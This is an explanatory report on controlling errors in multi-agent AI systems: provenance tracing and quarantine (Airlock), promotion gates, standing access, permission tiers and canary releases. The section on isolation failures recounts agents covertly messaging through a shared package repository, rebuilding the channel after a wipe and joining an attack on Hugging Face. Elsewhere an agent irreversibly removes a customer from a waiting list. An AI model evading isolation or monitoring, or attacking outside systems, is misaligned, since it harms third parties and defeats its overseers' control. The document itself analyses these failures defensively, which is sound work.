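The sink guard protected the lamp, but users kept receiving tainted answers. The automation agent also lost all its commands, although it had nothing to do with the error. The optimized cut let through nearly as many tainted answers as the sink guard, because the experimenters had classed answers as unprotected. In a hospital or a bank, a wrong answer can do more harm than a wrong lamp command, so a team has to decide which outputs count as production before it builds the gate.

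If the company with the fax numbers closes its promotion gate to every agent, the 20 columns are safe for the moment. But the false note stays in the shared file, and the form agent may still act on it in places the gate doesn't cover. When the gate reopens, the migration agents can submit the same scripts again. Somebody has to correct the note and find the work that depended on it.

Rejecting the requests already in the queue isn't enough either. Zhan and colleagues counted 76 tainted effects that could still be prevented when a late alert arrived. Agents had issued only one of them by then, and the other 75 came from tasks that hadn't yet run.

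A more selective gate could hold only the requests that depend on tainted work. Zhan and colleagues call this an exit guard and tested it in simulation. When tainted agents didn't take undeclared actions or create extra tasks, the guard gave the same clean result as the optimized cut in 839 of 840 runs. When they did, its share of clean runs was 5.3 percentage points lower than the cut's, because agents it left running kept tainting others.

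That result is promising for promotion gates. Each promotion configuration could list the outputs the agent used, such as the version of the notes file, and the executor could refuse a request if any of them was tainted. One complaint about the note would then block all 20 scripts, while an unrelated change to the invoice table could still go through. The list must come from a log the agent can't control, because an agent might omit a source that influenced it.

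### Airlock with language models and real lamps

Most of the comparisons used scripted workers that followed fixed plans. This makes controls easy to compare but shows little about how language models react to a faulty input, so Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 trials in which agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. The trials used six combinations of models, including a local Qwen model, GPT, Gemini and Claude Opus 5.5.

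The experimenters corrupted one booking before an agent read it, and in every such run the agent accepted it. An agent usually has no reason to doubt a plausible calendar entry, so this doesn't necessarily show poor judgement. When the root planner read the corrupted entry, at least six other agents worked from the resulting plan.

After the alert, the agents produced 135 wrong lamp commands or room announcements without containment, and none with either of Airlock's responses. When the root planner was affected, full quarantine also stopped the assistant from answering any of its six questions. With the optimized cut, it correctly answered all but the one about the corrupted room.

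The team checked the gateway's log against the smart-home software's own history. All 1,870 recorded lamp changes matched a command in the log, and none of the 704 commands that Airlock held switched a lamp. This is good evidence that agents had no other way to control the lamps, but a company's production database can usually be accessed in more ways than a lamp can.

In another trial, closer to software work, Codex and Google's Antigravity reviewed a document and Claude Code revised it. Three times, a shared store gave a reviewer an old version. Airlock's decision each time was to hold publication, and it came about a minute before the deadline. Airlock was running in observe mode, which presumably means it recorded its decisions without enforcing them.

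The trial also showed that tracing can mark too much. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock treats everything the agent received as used. Three pieces of outdated text led Airlock to mark 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared board as tainted. When an agent opened a tainted document to repair it, Airlock marked the repair as tainted too. A team would need a way to declare corrected work clean, which adds another approval that someone could get wrong.

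### What Airlock needs in order to work

The results come from a preprint by the system's developers. They logged their predictions before each set of runs and report several that failed, which is reassuring, though nobody outside the project held the log. The larger uncertainty is whether a company could reproduce the conditions of the main tests.

The most important condition is an early, accurate alert. EdgeCitadel can detect some errors by itself, such as a task that exceeds its permissions or time limit. It caught 35 of 36 such faults in a test. The false note about fax numbers breaks no such limit, so the alert would have to come from a person or another monitoring system. If the finance department complains seven weeks later, all 20 scripts may already have run. Airlock doesn't reverse effects that happened before the alert, and a run can count as clean even if it had such effects.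 In the smart-home service, a median of seven tainted lamp commands had already gone out when the late alert arrived.

A promotion gate can help contain an error because approval takes time. A lamp command may run within a second, but a migration script might wait an hour for a reviewer, and an alert during that hour can still stop it. Teams that shorten approvals to a few seconds lose some of this protection.

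An alert may also be about a symptom rather than the cause. The finance department, for example, would report a broken spreadsheet rather than the false line in the agents' notes that broke it. Airlock can search backwards through the provenance graph for likely causes. In simulation, the true cause ranked first in 37% of cases and among the first three in 97%. In 36 runs on real machines, the symptom always ranked first and the true cause second. Starting containment from the top candidate still gave a clean result in 27 of the 36 runs. All nine failures were in a workflow where a corrupted root plan had reached every agent, so some of the tainted work was in branches that couldn't be traced from the symptom.

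The prototype also can't yet handle many agents. Zhan and colleagues ran a 63-agent workflow across 16, 32 or 63 simulated sites on two machines, and only one of 22 runs was clean after the alert. The central controller fell behind in processing the sites' logs, by over 25 seconds even on the lowest of the paper's conflicting figures. Airlock was cautious during the runs, never declaring an error contained or releasing a hold early, but it couldn't stop effects that went ahead before the relevant log entries arrived.

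Waiting would solve part of this problem for database changes. An executor could hold a script until the controller has processed every log entry up to the request. A minute's delay hardly matters when dropping a column, but it would be unacceptable when controlling a lamp or a factory machine.

### When isolation between agents fails

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Zhan and colleagues summarise the incident from reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all held valid credentials for a shared software package repository, which they used to exchange messages.

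Monitoring flagged the activity, but its significance wasn't apparent and the run continued. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, where roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined the attack.

This differs from the fax number case, where other agents accept one agent's mistake as true, but in both cases the agents used access they already had. Someone who checked the credentials one by one might have found each reasonable. The fault showed only when the credentials were considered together, because any agent that can write to a place other agents read can send them messages. A team that wants isolated agents should list every shared place the agents can write to, including package repositories, caches and issue trackers.

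Wiping the repository removed the messages but evidently left new agents with a way to communicate. Separate repositories, or read-only access to a common one, would have closed that channel. A gate on connections to the internet could have protected Hugging Face even if the agents still exchanged messages, provided they had no way around it.

Airlock might not have helped much. It tracks only the messages and files that pass through its supervising programs, so agents using an unregistered repository would leave no links in the provenance graph. Its design also assumes that agents don't adapt to evade its controls.

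### Evidence from deployed systems

Neither Zhan and colleagues nor SecureFlag describes a deployed system in which a promotion gate stopped a cascade. The strongest evidence that such a gate could work is the sink guard's 54 clean runs on a testbed with planted faults.

It might be hard to tell when a gate has stopped an error from spreading. If the company's reviewer rejects 20 scripts that drop `fax_number`, the records will show 20 rejected changes. To show that the gate stopped a cascade, the company would have to trace all 20 back to the same line in the notes file, but an ordinary approval log doesn't record what each agent had read.

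## Which actions can an agent take on production without a fresh approval?

An agent can reasonably act on production without a fresh approval when a mistake would have little effect and someone would notice it in time to undo it. Restarting one web server usually meets both conditions, but deleting a storage volume usually doesn't. There is a good case for standing access, which is permission that covers many future actions, because requiring a separate approval for every action can also do harm.

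### The case for standing access

Suppose one of the company's web servers hangs at three in the morning and some customers can't place orders. An agent could restart it within a minute, while an engineer might need twenty minutes to wake up, log in and read the request. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) outlines an agent for a telecom operator that has five minutes to handle each alert. The agent repairs low-priority faults by itself and passes high-priority ones to people. Delay probably does the most harm on the high-priority alerts, so the design lets the agent act alone where mistakes do little harm, even though speed matters more elsewhere. The paper reports no trial of the design, but the choice is sensible. Urgency justifies standing access only if the repair is fairly safe, as a restart is.

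Other work can only be done on live systems. Staging logs don't contain real customers' errors, so an agent that investigates those errors has to read production logs. At the Advanced Photon Source (APS), an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, some agents work on the one particle accelerator that every experiment there depends on. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of the accelerator's power-supply readings arrive too fast to archive, so the data exist only if a person or an agent requests them from the running machine.

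Some actions are also too frequent to review one by one. If an agent adjusts 5,000 prices a day and each review takes 30 seconds, the reviews take almost 42 hours a day. People who see that many prompts tend to approve them without reading, so the reviews would catch few mistakes.

These are strong arguments against approving every action separately. They don't justify giving the agent an administrator's key.

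### Promoting the access itself

The company can send the standing access through the promotion gate once, as an access right with fixed operations, limits and an expiry date. An invented record for the server could look like this:

```
kind:            access right
holder:          incident-agent
operation:       restart_web_server(server)
allowed_values:  web-1 to web-8
condition:       monitoring reports this server down for 2 minutes,
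                 and at least 6 of the others healthy
limit:           3 restarts per day, then call the on-call engineer
approver:        operations team, L. Brandt
valid_until:     2027-02-10
revocable_by:    any on-call engineer
```

The agent still gets no server password. It sends each request to the executor, which restarts a server only if

op(x) ∈ a.operations ∧ args(x) ∈ a.range ∧ cond(t) ∧ uses(t) < a.limit ∧ t < a.expiry

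Here op(x) is the requested operation, args(x) its settings, cond(t) the condition at time t, and uses(t) the number of times the agent has used the right that day. The admission rule for a single change tied the approval to one exact script, but this rule accepts any request within the limits. The approver should therefore consider the worst sequence of requests it allows, which here is three badly timed restarts a day until February.

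The condition for a restart has to come from the monitoring system, since an agent that misreads a log might report a healthy server as down. The daily limit also matters, because a server that needs a fourth restart probably has a fault that restarting won't fix, and an agent that keeps restarting it may hide the fault from the engineers.

One approval now covers many actions, so the extra work per task in the earlier cost condition almost disappears. If the limits are loose, the share of the loss prevented also falls.

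### Reversibility, reach and speed of detection

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine how much harm an error can do. Huang and Zhou also sort actions by reversibility and impact. Their gate first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person.

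Speed of detection deserves equal weight, because an action is reversible only for as long as the means of reversing it last:

t_notice + t_respond < t_undo

The left side is the time people take to notice a mistake and respond, and t_undo is how long they have to reverse it. ClickHouse allows a dropped table to be restored for only eight minutes, so by this test the table is lost for a team that checks its tables once a day.

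Slow detection also increases the damage. Suppose a wrong price loses the company $30 per order, and 40 orders arrive each hour. The company loses $300 if somebody notices after 15 minutes, and $16,800 if it takes 14 hours.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Reach | When would somebody notice a mistake? | Reasonable permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Not if data leaks | Everyone whose data is in the logs | Perhaps never | Standing access to masked logs |
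| Restarting one server | Mostly, though requests in progress may fail | One server of eight | Within minutes | Standing access with a daily limit |
| Changing a price | The price, yes; the orders, perhaps not | Everyone who buys the product | Minutes with an alarm, days without | Standing access within a narrow range |
| Deleting a storage volume | Only from a separate backup or during a deletion delay | Everything on the volume | Minutes if it's in use, months if it holds archives | Fresh approval |

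Whether an action needs a fresh approval depends on the set-up. Restarting the company's only database server, for example, should need one because it interrupts every customer. But an agent could have standing permission to delete test volumes that it created within the past hour, a limit that the PocketOS token lacked. The executor would have to check the creation record instead of relying on the volume's name.

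### When reading does harm

Reading logs changes nothing in production, but the logs may contain customers' addresses or a password that a programmer logged while debugging. The agent may copy these into a ticket, a message to another agent or a request to an outside service. IMDA warns that the risk grows if an agent has persistent memory, because it can carry sensitive data from one session into another.

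A password in a log can also give an agent with read access a way to get write access, as the password in the settings table did in the database trials.

Some requests that look read-only also involve a write. At the APS, an agent looking for the source of an unwanted 60 Hz motion in the electron beam first had to configure and fire a data-acquisition trigger. That is probably harmless, but a strictly read-only account would have blocked it. A team could permit that one trigger rather than grant general write access, which is far more than the task needs.

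A program outside the agent's control should remove secrets and personal details from the company's logs before the agent reads them. The agent should also have no unrestricted internet access, because the program will miss some secrets, and an agent that can't send data out can do less with the ones it finds.

### When a reversible write has a permanent effect

IMDA notes that changes may be hard to reverse if they trigger "downstream obligations", such as a contract or a sale. Suppose an agent enters a price of $10 instead of $100. Within five minutes, customers have ordered, and the shop has charged their cards and sent confirmations. When the agent corrects the price 15 minutes later, the price table is right again, but the orders remain, and some parcels may already be on their way.

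Even if the company limits each price change to 5%, an agent can still move the price a long way by repeating the change. The company therefore also needs to limit the total change from the last price a person approved, perhaps to 10%. It can also hold orders at a new price for 15 minutes before charging the card. This gives it time to cancel them if the price is wrong, but makes confirmations slightly slower.

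GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes a real case that Australia's cybersecurity agency publicised in August 2026. An agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task, and couldn't reverse the removal. Even a small edit like this can have a lasting effect, because the agent may lack permission to put the name back, and somebody else may take the free place in the meantime.

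### Three permission tiers

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of the software around AI models, divide an agent's permissions into three tiers:

| Tier | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Browsing code, retrieving information, inspecting programs without running them, analysing logs |
| Sandbox-edit | Editing files, running tests and temporarily installing packages in an isolated workspace |
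| Full-access | Network access, credentials, deployments, publishing packages, destructive file operations, rewriting a repository's history |

The proposal would require human approval for actions in the full-access tier, because their consequences can extend beyond the sandbox. This works reasonably well for an agent that writes software, since it can do most of its work in the first two tiers and ask for approval before deploying anything.

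The tiers are less useful for an agent that operates production. Restarting a server, changing a price and deleting a volume all need credentials for live systems, so they belong in the top tier and would need a person's approval. Log analysis is in the lowest tier whatever the logs contain. The middle tier also has a practical problem because installing a package usually requires network access, which belongs to the tier above. A team can avoid this by keeping a local store of approved packages.

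Fu and colleagues partly correct this later in the survey by arguing that permissions should depend on a command's arguments, the state of the environment, the sensitivity of the data and the expected side effects, as well as on the tool. Similarly, in the restart record above, the server's name and health determine whether the request goes through. They list predicting side effects as an open problem, and the survey doesn't test whether agents under these tiers do less damage. The three tiers are a sensible starting point for a team with no permission policy, but production access needs finer rules.

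### Releasing a change to a few users first

A canary release applies a change to a small share of traffic before everyone gets it. Suppose the company has a new version of its customer-service agent. A router sends 1% of customers to the new version and the rest to the old one. A monitoring program compares failures, complaints and refunds between the two groups. If the new version does worse by more than a set margin, the router automatically sends everyone back to the old version. Otherwise, the share rises in steps, perhaps to 5%, 25% and then 100%.

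If the company receives 200,000 requests a day, the new version handles about 2,000 of them on the first day. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 then has a chance of

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

of appearing at least once. It would affect two requests on average, compared with 200 in a full release. But the monitoring program might not react. If 1% of requests fail anyway, it would expect about 20 failures, and chance alone could easily add or remove four or five. Automatic rollback is therefore good at catching common faults. For rare and serious ones, such as an agent cancelling the wrong booking, the company needs an alarm that a single event can set off.

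The method can also fail if it measures the wrong things. If an agent mistakenly cuts a price from $100 to $10, sales go up and technical errors stay flat. A monitor that tracks only sales and errors would count the mistake as a success and extend it to more customers. The comparison should include profit per order.

Rollback redirects future traffic, but it doesn't cancel bookings the new version has already made or recall emails it has already sent. Some changes also can't be limited to a share of traffic. All customers share one customer table, so dropping the `fax_number` column affects everyone at once.

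Operators can also widen an agent's standing access gradually. The incident agent might start with permission to restart only `web-8` and gain permission to restart the other seven servers after a month without problems. IMDA recommends a gradual roll-out combined with continuous monitoring. Fu and colleagues mention canary deployment and rollback for changes to the software that controls an agent, but only as future work. A canary that measured only costs would miss a risk they point out, which is that a new description of the agent's tools could reduce costs while weakening its permission limits.

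### Agents at a scientific facility

The APS accelerates electrons to produce X-rays for many experimental stations (beamlines). A mistaken command can damage an instrument or endanger people, so Du and colleagues treat an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". They recommend putting limits on movement, speed and exposure in the instrument's own control system where possible, and otherwise in ordinary program code. Requests outside the limits should fail before they reach the hardware.

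Within those limits, the agent chooses a tested routine and supplies its settings. In one session at a beamline for very fine X-ray imaging, a user asked for a detailed scan around the centre of a boundary in a sample. The agent found the boundary in earlier images, fitted a line to it and calculated the centre. It then called the scanning tool once with those coordinates, so it didn't have to write the motor commands. Such a tool can still scan the wrong place, but its code can keep the motors within their permitted range.

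Another safeguard is the shared queue that runs experiments on many of the beamlines. A tool server called BAIT MCP passes an agent's requests to this queue. The agent can read a motor's position at any time, but changing the position requires the same single slot that runs experiments, so the queue rejects the change while a scan is in progress. However, the queue can't detect when a person moves the motor through another program. BAIT MCP also has no approval step of its own, because its designers left approval to the program that runs the agent. Du and colleagues state that if that program omits the step, the agent will move hardware without review.

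The problem is harder at the accelerator, where a single control system has a few million channels and no natural division into separate instruments. Most of the agents' access there is read-only. When an agent may write, the platform checks the request against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each one. The facility currently restricts writing to well-defined measurement procedures. In one, the agent selects a configuration and runs an existing routine that varies the magnets and measures the quality of the electron beam. This restriction is the facility's choice, since the platform can also let agents compose their own control logic.

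Du and colleagues recommend that each approval name a specific target, a proposed change and the conditions under which it holds, and that the system check all of these again before acting. An agent's memory of a past approval must not authorise a later action. These recommendations are for a future control layer across the whole facility, whose central catalogue of tools doesn't exist yet. Under the plan, agents would first get common read-only access, then the ability to propose changes, and only later permission to carry out selected procedures.

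The three reported results are useful but anecdotal, and mainly diagnostic. One agent searched two years of records for failures in the devices that track the beam's position and identified the worst units for repair. The search for the 60 Hz motion found one power supply far above its peers, which staff have scheduled for inspection. Another comparison confirmed that a new feedback system had steadied the beam. The paper doesn't count wrong commands, refused requests or hours saved, so it provides good evidence that tightly limited agents can do valuable work on a live machine, but little evidence of how much harm the limits prevent.

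The accelerator platform can't yet settle conflicts between two agents trying to control the same part of the machine. Du and colleagues say this hasn't been a practical problem under the present restrictions. It will matter more if the facility widens write access.

### What governments advise

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first and most restrictive level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, the agent acts alone and people may audit its work afterwards. A price change would therefore need approval at the second level but probably not at the third. IMDA leaves the organisation to choose a level based on the risk.

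The framework includes a case from Dayos, a company that automates business software. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how severe and how reversible a mistake would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user's confirmation, subject to an audit every two weeks |
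| 30% | Accounting updates, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and act after an engineer approves |
| 10% | Production deployments, security and permission changes | Nothing |

The bottom row is stricter than a promotion gate, which would let the agent propose a deployment. The top row looks too relaxed. Dayos considers these actions fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor can read the account's messages long before the next audit. Granting an access request also changes somebody's permissions, a task the company otherwise reserves for people. Dayos reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case includes no error rate.

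The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and, according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, to expand agents' autonomy only as security controls mature. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they want a human to approve actions where "the cost of error is high", such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records.

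IMDA and the six agencies agree about deletion. They could differ about restarting the hung web server, depending on whether that counts as a "system reset". The agencies require approval because of the consequences of an error, which are minor when seven other servers are running. Their guidance therefore seems compatible with standing permission to restart one server, but not the whole system.

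Both documents are advice. Law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the Singapore framework as a best-practice guide. The joint guidance uses firmer language, calling human oversight and monitoring "essential prerequisites", but creates no legal duty by itself. It may still influence what regulators expect. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies to prepare for rising compliance expectations and keep records of how they reduce the risks.

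Binding duties come instead from laws and contracts. In many countries, data-protection law applies to personal details in a log whether a person or an agent reads them. Contract and consumer law determine whether the company must honour the $10 price. A customer can also make part of the advice binding through a contract, for instance by requiring human approval before any agent deletes that customer's data.
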